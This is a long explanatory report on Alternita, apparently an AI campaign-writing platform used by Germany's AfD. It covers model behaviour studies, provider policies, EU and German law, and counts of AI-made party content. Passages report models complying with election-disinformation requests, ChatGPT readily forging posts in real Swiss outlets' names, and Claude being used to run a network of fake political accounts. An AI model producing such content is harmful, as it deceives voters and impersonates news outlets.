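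Williams, Burke-Moore, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested openly dishonest requests in a larger study, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. They gave 13 models 2,200 requests for material that a British disinformation campaign could use, along with 50 harmless election requests. Most models broadly complied. The few that refused the malicious requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, and they were more likely to refuse when the requested text took a right-wing perspective.

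That result makes the lack of refusals in Correctiv's tests unsurprising, since the reporters asked for sharp opinion, not invented facts about an election. It also gives some support to the complaint that models treat the right less generously. However, the models in the study are several generations old, and the companies have since worked on political balance.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political balance in language models. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on American politics, with each pair asking for the same task from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A language model graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and refused about 3% of requests, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and refused about 5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product,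 and results on American politics are a poor guide to how a model handles requests about the AfD. Still, the low refusal rates suggest that leading models will normally write partisan text on request.

Models differ more in how they handle hateful material. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 chats with six models for its AI Index, published in January 2026. It scored how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas. Claude came first with 80 out of 100, ahead of ChatGPT and Gemini, and xAI's Grok came last with 21. The scores suggest that the choice of supplier could affect what a tool like Alternita does with an extremist article, although they are not refusal rates.

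In August 2026, Correctiv's Swiss newsroom reported in *KI-Test* (Niederhäuser, 2026) that chatbots could easily produce fake posts in the name of real Swiss news outlets. It found the most serious gaps at the most widely used provider and reported that ChatGPT readily made the forgeries. Impersonating a newspaper breaks OpenAI's rules much more clearly than writing an angry post about migration does. If the public chatbot produced such forgeries, a party tool would hardly need special treatment to get its posts written.

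None of these studies gives a refusal rate for German far-right posts written under a party's instructions.

### What the companies did about Alternita and other political uses

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have commented publicly on Alternita, and Ellerton's account contains no reply from any of them. No report describes a suspended account, but providers seldom announce action against an individual customer. One of the companies could have quietly cut the firm off, and the platform could have continued with the other two.

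After the story appeared, OpenAI restated in its election update of 20 October 2026 that it prohibits scaled campaign messaging, including images and video. The update concerns the American midterm elections and doesn't mention the AfD. OpenAI's new November policy requires businesses to get approval before giving others direct access to its models, but exempts applications that only use a model to power their features. Going by the reporting, Alternita would be exempt.

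The closest precedent is from January 2024, when OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a start-up that had used its technology to build Dean.Bot. A political action committee supporting Dean Phillips, a congressman then seeking the Democratic nomination for president, had commissioned the chatbot, which imitated him. OpenAI acted after The Washington Post reported on the bot, and cited its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent. Like Alternita, Dean.Bot was an openly partisan tool for a lawful campaign. But it also imitated a real person, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would act against campaigning alone.

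In 2023 OpenAI objected to how another company was promoting its technology for political use. Futurism's *This is what it took?*, citing the news site Semafor, described this as the first known case of its kind. Alternita's marketing promises party members quick campaign content, so OpenAI could raise the same objection without access to private records.

Most of the enforcement actions the companies have published involve people who hide who they are. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for clients with different political aims. The service used Claude to write the accounts' comments and decide when each account should like, share or reply to a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, though none of their content went viral. Anthropic banned the operators' accounts.

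In its June 2025 threat report, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably run from Russia, that were used to write German-language posts about the 2025 federal election for a Telegram channel and an X account. The posts supported the AfD and attacked the United States and NATO. OpenAI did not accuse the AfD of taking part. The same report describes a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments praising the country's president. The comments were then posted on TikTok and Facebook from accounts with little other activity.

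Google's threat researchers reported in January 2025 that groups linked to Iran, China and Russia had used Gemini for influence operations. Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of that use. Much of it was ordinary work such as translation, research and drafting, and Google was mainly concerned with who was doing it and why.

Alternita has little in common with these operations. A registered company made it, the party planned to present it at its own conference, and Weidel is easily identifiable. The bot army Beckedahl imagines would be the kind of activity all three companies regularly shut down. OpenAI's campaign rule covers Alternita, but a member who publishes an angry post under the party's logo is much further from the companies' usual targets.

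### Should a provider serve every lawful party?

One argument for giving the AfD equal access is that German courts have not banned the party and millions of people vote for it. If three American companies supplied its competitors but refused the AfD, they would influence a German election through a decision that voters could not reverse. The AfD's disadvantage would grow as parties came to rely on AI for routine work, much as a party without email would struggle today.

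Anthropic's policy forbids "material support" for organisations associated with "hateful behavior". An opponent of the AfD could argue that this covers the entire party, and therefore even its notices of public meetings. Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, would then be badly placed to decide a question close to the one that the Verfassungsschutz and the party have been fighting over in court.

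OpenAI's rule avoids this problem because it bans campaign tools for everyone, but it is neutral in practice only if OpenAI enforces it equally. If the company suspended Alternita after a newspaper story and left other parties' tools alone, it would in effect be choosing between parties. A uniform ban may also hurt a small party more than a large one, since the large party can pay writers instead.

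Those who want providers to take responsibility argue that a language model writes the sentences in a post, and that the most aggressive wording may come from the model rather than the user. They think the provider therefore contributes to a hateful post in a way that the maker of a word processor doesn't, and that the customer's legal status is no excuse. Ellerton similarly asks whether the three companies take their own rules seriously and will enforce them as they have elsewhere.

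Equal access may also benefit some parties more than others. Stephanie Geise, a communication researcher at the University of Bremen, argues in *Rechte KI-generierte Inhalte in Politik und Wahlkampf* (2026), an article from the university's ZeMKI institute, that far-right parties have fewer scruples about ethically questionable methods. The article also cites press reports that the AfD benefits from other parties' fairness. If that is right, a party willing to use the same tool for provocation gains more from it. A supporter of equal access could answer that the other parties should campaign better, and that one side's restraint is not a reason to take tools from the other.

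The two positions conflict less if providers judge the text instead of the customer. A provider could write the AfD's press release and refuse the "rainbow dictatorship" post, as long as it refused an equally hostile post from any other party. This would satisfy the demands for equal treatment and responsibility, but only if people could agree on what "equally hostile" means. Equal treatment is hard to check. Williams and colleagues found that models refused right-wing requests more often, but the models may have been biased, or the right-wing requests may have contained more that a fair judge would refuse.

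*An update on our election safeguards* names three outside organisations that are reviewing, at Anthropic's request, how its models handle freedom of expression, including political conversations. One is The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Such a review could compare how the models respond to equivalent requests from different German parties, with each party's instructions in place, and publish the refusals.

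Refusal would also have a limited effect on the AfD. An American company can keep its own product out of the campaign, but it probably can't stop the party from using AI. The party's firm could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no provider could see the requests or cut off access. The drafts might be somewhat worse, but short angry posts don't require the best model available.

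## Which laws apply to the platform and its posts?

Markus Beckedahl told Correctiv that Alternita puts the AfD in a "legal gray area". Ellerton, who quotes the remark, doesn't say which laws Beckedahl meant. That was a fair description in July 2026, when no rule in force clearly required a label on an ordinary party post written with AI. Since then, the EU's AI Act has begun to require visible labels on many realistic AI-made pictures and hidden marks in the output of tools like Alternita. Text that a person has properly checked can still appear without a label.

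In a hypothetical case, a member of the Bundestag uploads a news article about a stabbing to Alternita. It produces an eighty-word text demanding an end to asylum, with a photorealistic image of young men crowding a station platform at night. An adviser checks the text and the politician approves it. In December 2026, the politician publishes the text and image on their own Facebook page, without paying to promote them or mentioning AI.

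### When the AI Act's rules began to apply

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. Article 50 contains the rules on marking and labelling. The most detailed guide to it is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

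| Rule in the AI Act | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on seriously harmful manipulation | In force | In force |
| Visible labels, added by whoever uses the system | Not yet | In force since 2 August |
| Hidden marks, added by the maker of an existing system | Not yet | In force since 2 December |
| Duties for "high-risk" systems such as election software | Not yet | Postponed to December 2027 |

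In July, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the last two dates. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that makers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add the hidden marks. Correctiv's reporters were using Alternita in early July, so the party's firm could claim this extra time, which has now run out. Politicians and party branches got no extension for visible labels.

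The longer delay could matter more to Alternita. According to another law firm, A&O Shearman (2026), the amending law sets fixed later dates for the duties on high-risk systems. These include AI intended to influence an election or how people vote, and Alternita is marketed as a tool for producing campaign content. If Alternita counts as high-risk, the company behind it will have to assess the system's risks, document how it works, keep logs and register it in an EU database. The AI Act exempts software whose output the public doesn't see directly, such as a tool for planning campaign logistics. The company could argue that voters see a member's post and not Alternita's draft, but that argument is hard to defend when a member publishes the draft unchanged.

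The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, so it already covered Alternita when Correctiv tested it. It prohibits AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An angry post that readers can recognise as a party's argument is far from meeting those conditions.

The labelling duties don't apply to older material, but the cut-off depends on when a deepfake was made and when a text was first published. A deepfake made before 2 August needs no label, even if a politician publishes it later. Text generated with Alternita in July needs one if it is first published in September, unless a person has reviewed it. The outputs in Correctiv's tests therefore broke none of the labelling rules in Article 50.

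### The firm's duty to mark Alternita's output

The AI Act requires the provider of an AI system to add hidden marks. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The party's firm fits this definition even though it rents the underlying models. Article 50 doesn't apply directly to those models. The European Commission encourages their makers to build in marks, partly to help firms that build on the models, but the duty remains with the party's firm.

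A hidden mark is a signal that software can detect, such as a faint pattern in a picture's pixels or a record stored in the file. The firm can rely on its supplier's mark, such as Google's SynthID watermark, if the mark survives when Alternita places the picture in a party template. Text is harder to mark. A record stored in the file is lost when someone copies the words into Facebook, and a watermark based on word choice is hard to detect in an eighty-word post. The AI Act allows for this by requiring reliable marks only as far as technically feasible.

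Software that only assists with standard editing is exempt. According to the law firm William Fry's summary of the guidelines, this covers grammar correction and translation. AI summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change the meaning, style or structure of a text. Turning a news report about a stabbing into a demand to end asylum changes all three.

A provider that ignores the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. If the party's firm counts as small and had a turnover of €500,000, the maximum fine for one breach would be €15,000.

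National authorities supervise most of these systems. The German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for telecoms and energy networks, as the main authority for the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, which isn't the case for Alternita.

### The politician's duty to label pictures and unchecked text

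The deployer is responsible for visible labels. This is the person or organisation that decides to use an AI system and how to use it. When employees use Alternita on a party's instructions, the party is the deployer. For a politician's page, the deployer could be the politician, the party or the parliamentary group, depending on who controls the work.

The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission extends this to people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. A member of parliament who posts about asylum is doing their job, so the exemption doesn't cover them, and a volunteer who posts for a local branch is acting on the branch's behalf. But an ordinary AfD member who shares an Alternita picture on a private account may not have to label it. The line between a private supporter and a party campaigner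 is hard to draw, and the platform exists to give both the same material.

The AI Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include invented people who could plausibly exist. The invented station scene meets that test, and a voter scrolling past could easily take it for a photograph of an actual crowd. It therefore very probably needs a label, even if the politician didn't intend to deceive anyone.

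The burning rainbow flag from Correctiv's test is harder to classify. A photo-like picture of someone burning the flag in a recognisable street could pass for a real event, while a flag in flames against a black background looks more like a poster. A cartoon would normally fall outside the definition of a deepfake. Deepfakes in satire and art still need a disclosure. Creators may place it where it doesn't spoil the work, but only if the work is obviously satirical or artistic. A picture meant to inform as well as amuse needs an ordinary label.

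The picture needs a visible label as well as the hidden watermark. Readers must be able to notice the label without special software, at the latest when they first see the picture. A politician can use a social network's labelling tool if the result is clear. A line in the page's terms of use wouldn't be enough.

The rule for text is narrower, covering only AI-written text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission counts opinions as information. A post about asylum qualifies, although a bare slogan might be too short to communicate anything. The deployer can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

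For this exception to apply, the Commission expects someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A quick look before publishing, a spelling correction or a check by another AI system isn't enough. The adviser in the example would have to compare the post's claims about the stabbing with reliable information and be free to change or reject the draft. If the politician then asks Alternita for sharper wording, someone must review the new version before the exception applies again.

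The person responsible should also be easy to identify. A politician's page with a German legal notice, the *Impressum*, usually provides a name and contact details. A busy branch volunteer is more likely to fail the review requirement, since a tool advertised as producing a post in five minutes leaves little time for checking facts. An outsider can't tell from the finished post whether anyone checked them, so the authority would have to ask for evidence, such as notes or an edited draft.

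The label wouldn't limit what the politician may write. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Article 50 requires openness about AI but does not restrict what people use it for. Whether a post is labelled doesn't determine whether it is truthful or breaks the criminal law.

### Political advertising

EU Regulation 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Its definition of political advertising covers messages by or for a party or politician, unless they are purely private or commercial, and includes messages normally produced by paid services or in-house by a party. An unpaid post on a politician's page can therefore be political advertising.

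On the most natural reading of the regulation, the politician's post doesn't need an advertising notice. The regulation places most of its transparency duties on businesses that provide advertising services and on publishers that carry the advertisements, and Facebook receives no payment for the post. The duties would apply if the politician paid Facebook to show it to more people, or paid an influencer to repeat it.

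A paid political advertisement must carry a label identifying it as such and naming its sponsor. Where relevant, it must also identify the election it concerns and disclose targeting. A longer notice gives details such as the amount spent and the source of the money. The rules on targeting with personal data apply more widely and generally require the person's explicit consent.

The party's firm could itself count as an advertising service provider if local branches pay Alternita to write their posts, because the regulation covers preparing political messages for payment. The firm would then have to keep records of its customers and what they paid. The regulation exempts purely ancillary services, and the firm could argue that a writing tool is no different from a design program. That argument is weaker for Alternita than for general-purpose software, because the platform supplies the party's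 positions and style.

The regulation applies directly in Germany, but national law has to name the supervisors and set the penalties. The German government's implementing bill makes the Bundesnetzagentur the lead supervisor and has data protection authorities oversee targeting. The regulation allows fines of up to 6% of a sponsor's or provider's annual income, budget or turnover. For the AfD, whose 2024 income was €36.3 million, that would be about €2.2 million.

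The AfD regards the stricter rules as the "gezielte Ausschaltung politischer Wettbewerber" ("deliberate elimination of political competitors"), according to Das Parlament, the Bundestag's weekly newspaper. The complaint has some basis, because Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, stopped selling political advertisements in the EU instead of taking on the new duties. A party that gets little favorable press coverage loses a paid way to reach voters.

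However, the companies no longer sell advertisements to any party, and the AfD can still post for free. *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026), an article for the digital rights website netzpolitik.org, finds that campaigns in eastern Germany seem to have become more varied without the advertisements. Dachwitz also argues that the networks' ranking algorithms have become more important and reward populism. If he is right, the change may have helped the AfD on balance, and it makes a tool for writing free posts more valuable.

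### What social networks must do

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, creates duties for Facebook in the example, but none for the politician or the party's firm. Facebook must let people report a post they believe is illegal, decide on the report and explain any removal to the politician, who can appeal. It doesn't have to search for illegal posts in advance, and it isn't liable for one until it knows about it.

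Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including those to elections. Under the DSA, one measure they may take is to mark deceptive images clearly. The European Commission notes that this covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary photo editing. Facebook could therefore label the station picture, but the politician would still be responsible under the AI Act.

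The Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, while the Bundesnetzagentur coordinates enforcement in Germany. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. That case concerned misleading verification badges, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so it offers little guidance on provocative posts.

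A platform that removes a party's posts too readily can also face a court order to restore them. In May 2019, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore the page of Der III. Weg, a small neo-Nazi party, until the European election was over. The court made this urgent ruling by comparing the harm that a wrong decision either way would cause, and it left open how far the constitution binds a private network.

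### Incitement and free speech

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, on *Volksverhetzung* (incitement to hatred), sets the main limit on the content of posts made with Alternita. It punishes stirring up hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or against another part of the population, in a way that could disturb public peace. It also covers calls for violent or arbitrary measures against these groups, and attacks on human dignity through insults or malicious slurs. The basic offence carries three months to five years in prison. Anyone who publishes a post is responsible for its words, even if AI wrote them.

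The invented post demands an end to asylum, which German law allows people to advocate. It would be legally riskier if it called asylum seekers vermin or described them all as murderers. Courts judge a post as a whole, including its picture. A caption presenting the invented crowd as the stabber's accomplices could turn criticism of policy into an attack on a group.

"Comprehensive remigration", the phrase from Correctiv's migration test, is harder to judge. Article 5 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects even sharp or offensive opinions. Before convicting someone for an ambiguous statement, a court must give good reasons for rejecting its lawful meanings. In 2010 the Constitutional Court overturned convictions over a far-right poster in Augsburg that called for an "Aktion Ausländer-Rückführung" ("campaign to repatriate foreigners"), because the lower courts hadn't shown that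 it attacked human dignity. A prosecutor would face a similar problem with an Alternita post that doesn't specify who should leave.

The problem would be smaller if the post named German citizens of foreign origin. In June 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that a version of remigration that treats such citizens as second-class violates human dignity. The case was about a ban on the far-right magazine *Compact*, not a criminal charge, and the court lifted the ban anyway. A party that leaves "remigration" undefined therefore makes a conviction less likely.

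Section 130 can protect gay and transgender people as a part of the population, but the phrase "rainbow dictatorship" is mainly an attack on politics. German law prohibits burning the German and EU flags and publicly burning those of foreign states, but it has no such rule for the rainbow flag.

Public prosecutors handle incitement cases, but they can charge a member of the Bundestag only if parliament lifts the member's immunity. The stronger protection for speeches in the chamber doesn't cover Facebook posts. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so a case against the makers of Alternita would require proof that a particular person knowingly helped with an offence. Providing a general writing tool would hardly be enough. A system prompt demanding insults against an ethnic group could be important evidence.

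Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, only the Constitutional Court can ban a party, and until it does, public authorities can't punish the party for its aims. They also have to give parties equal opportunities. A regulator could fine the AfD for an unlabelled deepfake, but would have to treat the same picture from the Social Democrats the same way. The regulator couldn't shut down Alternita just because it considers the AfD extremist.

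### Automated accounts

The Medienstaatsvertrag, a media treaty between Germany's states, regulates social bots. If a program runs an account that looks like a person's and sends automatically created posts, the account holder must say so clearly next to each post. State media authorities oversee this rule and can order the holder to comply.

The rule doesn't apply to the politician in the example, who pressed "publish" on a draft written by a machine. It would clearly apply to the bot army Beckedahl warned about if its accounts pose as people. The treaty also covers software that automatically sends text prepared earlier, which, read literally, could include a scheduled post on a politician's personal page. If Correctiv is right that Weidel's channels are connected to Alternita, it would matter whether the software can publish there by itself or only prepares drafts.

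Under a separate duty in the AI Act, the maker of a bot that replies to voters must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August and concerns conversations, so it doesn't apply to ordinary posts.

### Party ownership and money

German parties may own companies. The Political Parties Act requires them to report income from companies and to list their shareholdings in the annual accounts, with each company's name, location and the size of the stake. Any stake the AfD itself holds in the firm should therefore be listed. Shares that board members own privately would not be, so it matters whether the firm is "the party's company" or "a company of the board". The accounts for 2026 aren't due until the end of September 2027.

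If someone outside the party pays for Alternita, or outside money lets the firm sell it to branches below cost, the benefit may count as a donation. The party must name anyone who gives it more than €10,000 in a year. It can't accept large donations from outside the EU, with limited exceptions, or any money from a parliamentary group. A group also can't spend its public funds on party work, so it matters whether parliamentary or party staff use Alternita for a politician's page.

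Campaign material can count as a donation, as an earlier AfD case shows. In 2016 the Swiss public relations firm Goal AG supplied posters, flyers and advertisements for the campaign of Jörg Meuthen, then one of the party's leaders. The Bundestag administration treated the help as an illegal donation worth €89,800 and demanded three times that amount, €269,400. Berlin's administrative court upheld the demand in January 2020. Nothing published about Alternita suggests that it involves an illegal donor.

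### Who owes what for the example post

| Who | Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The party's firm | Hidden marks in the picture and, where feasible, the text | Bundesnetzagentur | €15 million or 3% of turnover; the lower figure for a small firm |
| The politician | A visible AI label on the picture; none on the text if the review was thorough | Bundesnetzagentur | €15 million |
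| The politician | No incitement in the words or picture | Prosecutors and criminal courts | Five years in prison |
| Facebook | A decision on any report that the post is illegal, and measures against election risks | European Commission and Bundesnetzagentur | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| The AfD | Correct accounts of company shares and donations | Bundestag administration | Three times the value of an illegal donation |

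The politician's likely breach is therefore the missing label on the picture. A fine would be far below the maximum, because the authority has to consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. The politician could avoid the problem by replacing the station scene with an obvious cartoon or a genuine photograph, and could keep the text as it is.

Anyone who believes that a post breaks Article 50 can complain to the supervisory authority, which can also act on its own initiative. The published reports on Alternita mention no complaint, official inquiry or court case. A complaint about labelling would have to concern a post from after 2 August, and would need some evidence that Alternita or another AI system made it.

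## How much AI-made content do the AfD and its supporters publish?

In mid-2024, about one post in five on the AfD's main Facebook, Instagram and X accounts contained AI-made material. In the six weeks before the February 2025 federal election, about half the pictures on the party's Instagram account were AI-made. The evidence for 2026 covers individual campaigns and cases but includes no counts. Nobody has publicly traced a published post to Alternita.

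The counts cover pictures, videos and songs, but not text. A sixth finger or a garbled street sign can show that a picture is AI-made, but a short paragraph usually contains no such clue. Researchers therefore can't tell how many of the party's texts a language model wrote, although Alternita mainly produces text.

### The first AI-made campaigns

The AfD did well on social media before it had AI tools. The Markup's *Germany’s Far-Right Political Party, the AfD, Is Dominating Facebook This Election* (2021) used data from a panel of people who shared what Facebook showed them ahead of the 2021 federal election. Posts promoting the AfD appeared in their feeds more than three times as often as posts promoting its rivals.

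The AfD published its first AI pictures in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The German press took notice in March 2023, when Norbert Kleinwächter, then an AfD member of the Bundestag, posted an AI picture that showed migrants as a public threat. This history comes from *Generative AI and the German Far Right* (Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that monitors extremism. The study also cites an investigation by the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that the AfD often bought AI content from Tannwald Media, an agency owned by the far-right activist Alexander Kleine. Alternita offers ordinary members some of what the party had been buying from the agency.

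AI video reached the state campaigns in 2024. In September, shortly before Brandenburg voted, the AfD there published a film in which AI-made migrants menace an idyllic, old-fashioned version of the state. In January 2025, the media authority for Berlin and Brandenburg objected to the film's threatening pictures of dark-skinned people and ordered the party to delete it or hide it from anyone under 16. The AfD contested the order as censorship. The film had already drawn more than 30,000 views on Facebook and spread on TikTok and Instagram, according to *The AfD on Facebook* (2025), a study by Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation that promotes democracy.

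Days after the order, the Brandenburg party posted a similar film. It showed Black men harassing women and selling drugs, then federal ministers under arrest and migrants weeping as the authorities deported them. The film drew 7,600 views on Facebook and over 30,000 on X, which is modest for a state with about two million eligible voters, and some viewers must have lived elsewhere. The order concerned young viewers, so it did not stop the party from using AI again.

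### The party's own accounts before the 2025 election

Hiller and Maristany de las Casas collected 883 posts with AI-made content from 92 far-right accounts. The posts appeared between April 2023 and November 2024 on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. More than 350 came from the AfD, its regional branches or its politicians.

The ISD researchers searched specifically for AI content and aimed for about 200 posts from each network, so their total of 883 doesn't measure how common such posts were. Their figures for the party's main accounts are more informative because they compare AI posts with everything the accounts published. Between May and October 2024, AI content appeared in 23% of the posts on X, 19% on Instagram and 17% on Facebook. In October alone, AfD accounts in the sample published 26 AI posts on X, 21 on Instagram, four on Facebook and one on TikTok.

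Fewer than 2% of the AfD's AI posts carried any label, and the labels were often in tiny type at the edge of the picture. The researchers reported 192 posts from the whole collection to Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. A month later, none of the networks had added a label.

These percentages depend on spotting AI by eye, with some help from detection software. A single sign, such as waxy skin, misspelled words or a socially improbable scene, could be enough to include a post. Ordinary photo editing can produce some of these signs, so a few of the pictures may have been made without AI. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas think the collection misses more AI content than it wrongly includes, because image generators kept improving and large lettering can hide their mistakes.

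Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025) made a stricter count in *A new face of political advertising?*, including only pictures that AI had generated completely and leaving out edited photographs. They examined the Instagram accounts of the main German parties and several youth organisations from 12 January to 23 February 2025, the last six weeks of the campaign. Of 1,868 posts, 68 qualified, and 39 of those were the AfD's. Those 39 made up nearly half of what the party posted there, which implies an output of only about 80 pictures in six weeks. None of the 68 pictures carried a label.

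Geise and her colleagues tried to confirm their human coders' judgements with two commercial detection programs, which score a picture from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainly AI-made. For the pictures the coders suspected, the median score was 0.77 from one program and 0.02 from the other, so the researchers discarded both and relied on the coders. An authority enforcing the labelling rules would have the same problem with any picture that lacked a hidden mark.

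Few of the pictures were obviously hateful. Across all parties, 32 of the 68 were symbolic scenes and 26 showed invented "ordinary citizens", alone or in groups. The AfD used these invented supporters more than any other party. Only four pictures mainly showed a negative stereotype, two of them from the AfD. However, this classification covers only a picture's main motif, and the caption can be hostile even when the motif is not. One AfD image showed two ill-fitting versions of Friedrich Merz, the CDU leader, in a single scene, with the accusation that his party was financing terrorism against itself.

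Democracy Reporting International covered far more accounts but did not count the AI content. It used Meta's research database to follow 957 Facebook profiles and pages of the AfD and its politicians, from the national to the local level, between 1 December 2024 and 17 February 2025. These accounts published about 53,000 posts, or roughly 670 a day, which is less than one per account per day. This gives some idea of the party's ordinary output before Alternita became known.

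Meta lets researchers download posts only from larger accounts, so the statistics cover 13,597 of the 53,000 posts. The organisation had to read the rest on screen. It found that every level of the party used AI pictures and videos extensively and seldom labelled them. Local branches used them to mock opponents, mourn the victims of attacks, and wish followers good morning with an AfD coffee cup.

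An AI picture can mislead even when the event is real. In January 2025, a man from Afghanistan stabbed a two-year-old boy to death in Aschaffenburg. Björn Höcke, the AfD's leader in Thuringia, posted an AI picture of a dark-skinned man looming behind three light-haired children, although the boy came from an immigrant family. The post drew 3,900 reactions and 2,100 shares.

Democracy Reporting International often found the same pictures on national, state and local pages, so headquarters evidently had little trouble supplying its branches with material. If many branches have since started using Alternita, one sign would be fewer identical pictures and more variants with a local name or grievance. A researcher with access to Meta's database could look for that without knowing who uses the tool.

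### Supporters, songs and invented women

Far-right magazines, fan pages, music channels and individuals outside the party published at least half of the posts in ISD's collection. Supporters matter most on TikTok, which has banned the AfD's federal account since May 2022. AfD politicians and local branches published only 19% of the AI posts that the researchers collected there. Supporters re-upload the party's videos, partly so that copies survive if TikTok closes the original account.

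The collection includes 102 AI-made music videos. Many show blond Germans under threat from migrants and are set to catchy tunes that other users can add to their own clips. Most drew between 10 and 500 likes and shares. Six of the TikTok videos passed 10,000 likes, and all six urged viewers to support the AfD and "save Germany".

Three accounts presented AI-generated young women as real people. The best known, "Larissa Wagner", describes herself as a 22-year-old Christian from Brandenburg and has supposedly worked as an intern at the far-right magazine *Compact*. Posts by the three seldom drew more than ten comments, and commenters often pointed out that the women were AI-generated. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas also saw users defend the accounts by saying the message is what counts, so an AI label would have changed little for those users.

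AI pictures did better when the post asked people to spread them. Far-right users on X and Instagram publish "networking" posts that ask fellow "patriots" to like, comment and repost so that a hashtag trends. Some got up to 6,600 likes and 2,500 reposts. The picture may be a train in AfD blue, and it is hard to say how much it adds to the appeal for followers.

It is not always clear whether this material counts as party content. In its investigation, the Süddeutsche Zeitung found connections between Tannwald Media, the AfD and some of the outside pages that share AI material. But anyone can make a song about the AfD, and the party can't be held responsible for every song its supporters generate. Alternita would make party content harder to identify, because a member could post its drafts from a private account without naming the party.

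### Weidel, Musk and reach on X

The number of posts is a poor guide to how many people see them. Among the Facebook posts that Democracy Reporting International could download, 83% drew fewer than 1,000 likes, comments, shares and other reactions. Only 64 posts drew more than 20,000. Alice Weidel's page averaged 12,000 per post, nearly double the average for the national party's page. One of her most successful videos cut between AI-made scenes of happy children in an older Germany and of a column of male refugees. It drew more than 29,000 reactions and 8,100 shares.

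Weidel dominated X even more. *The Musk Effect* (2025), by the American research group DFRLab with the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, examined a year of posts by German politicians. Elon Musk, who owns X, endorsed the AfD there on 20 December 2024. Total views of AfD politicians' posts rose more than eightfold between the week of 9 December and the week of 23 December, while the number of posts fell by over 40%. The average post got at least 14 times as many views.

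The exact size of the jump is uncertain. DFRLab gives weekly totals of about 17,000 and 145,000 views, but reports more than 15 million views for a single Weidel post in the second of those weeks. Both totals may be missing the same number of zeros, in which case the ratio between them still holds.

Nearly all of the increase came through Weidel's account. Without it, the AfD's lead over the other parties on X quickly disappeared. Her six most-viewed posts after the endorsement all mentioned Musk, and four were in English. DFRLab also looked at the accounts that repeatedly shared each party's most popular posts. For the AfD, accounts that mainly post in German fell from 80% of the sharing before the campaign to just under 20% during it, while English-language accounts rose from 8% to almost 40%. Many of the new admirers were American Trump supporters, who can't vote in Germany.

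The researchers found no sign that X's ranking system had systematically favoured the AfD. Musk's following was enough to explain the surge. The study did not examine whether AI had made any of the posts, but it is relevant to Alternita because a writing tool can't supply the reach that Musk gave Weidel. She reached her largest audience because he reposted her to his more than 210 million followers, at a time when the party was publishing less. If Weidel's staff do use Alternita, as Correctiv reports, her channels would give its drafts a far larger audience than hundreds of local branches could.

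### Posters, anonymous groups and doubtful pictures in 2026

On 4 June 2026, a month before Correctiv's investigation, the AfD presented its posters for the Saxony-Anhalt state election. Its lead candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, said AI had generated or reworked the great majority of the pictures, according to *AfD-Wahlkampagne* (2026), a dpa report in Die Zeit. The state party alone planned to put up nearly 50,000 posters.

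The pictures showed landscapes that could be almost anywhere in the state, and a sunrise that stood for a new beginning. Siegmund stressed how positive they were. This is the broadest use of AI that the party has acknowledged, and the pictures look nothing like the posts from Correctiv's tests. His statement also combines two things that Geise's team treated separately, since brightening the sky in a real photograph counts as reworking it. Siegmund didn't mention Alternita in these remarks, and any image generator or agency could have supplied the pictures.

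The largest numbers in 2026 come from Facebook groups that may have no connection to the party. On 27 July the Austrian fact-checking organisation Mimikama surveyed 21 German-language political groups, 15 of which had the AfD, Weidel or Siegmund in their names. Mimikama's *Vier Facebook-Seiten verwalten 21 Gruppen mit AfD-Bezug* (2026) found the same four pages listed as administrators in every group. The pages had twelve followers in total, no profile pictures and no posts.

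Mimikama first put the groups' combined size at 662,196 memberships and later updated this to 677,756. Someone who belongs to five of the groups is counted five times. Mimikama mentions AI-made posts and disguised accounts in the network, but these figures don't measure how much AI content the groups contain.

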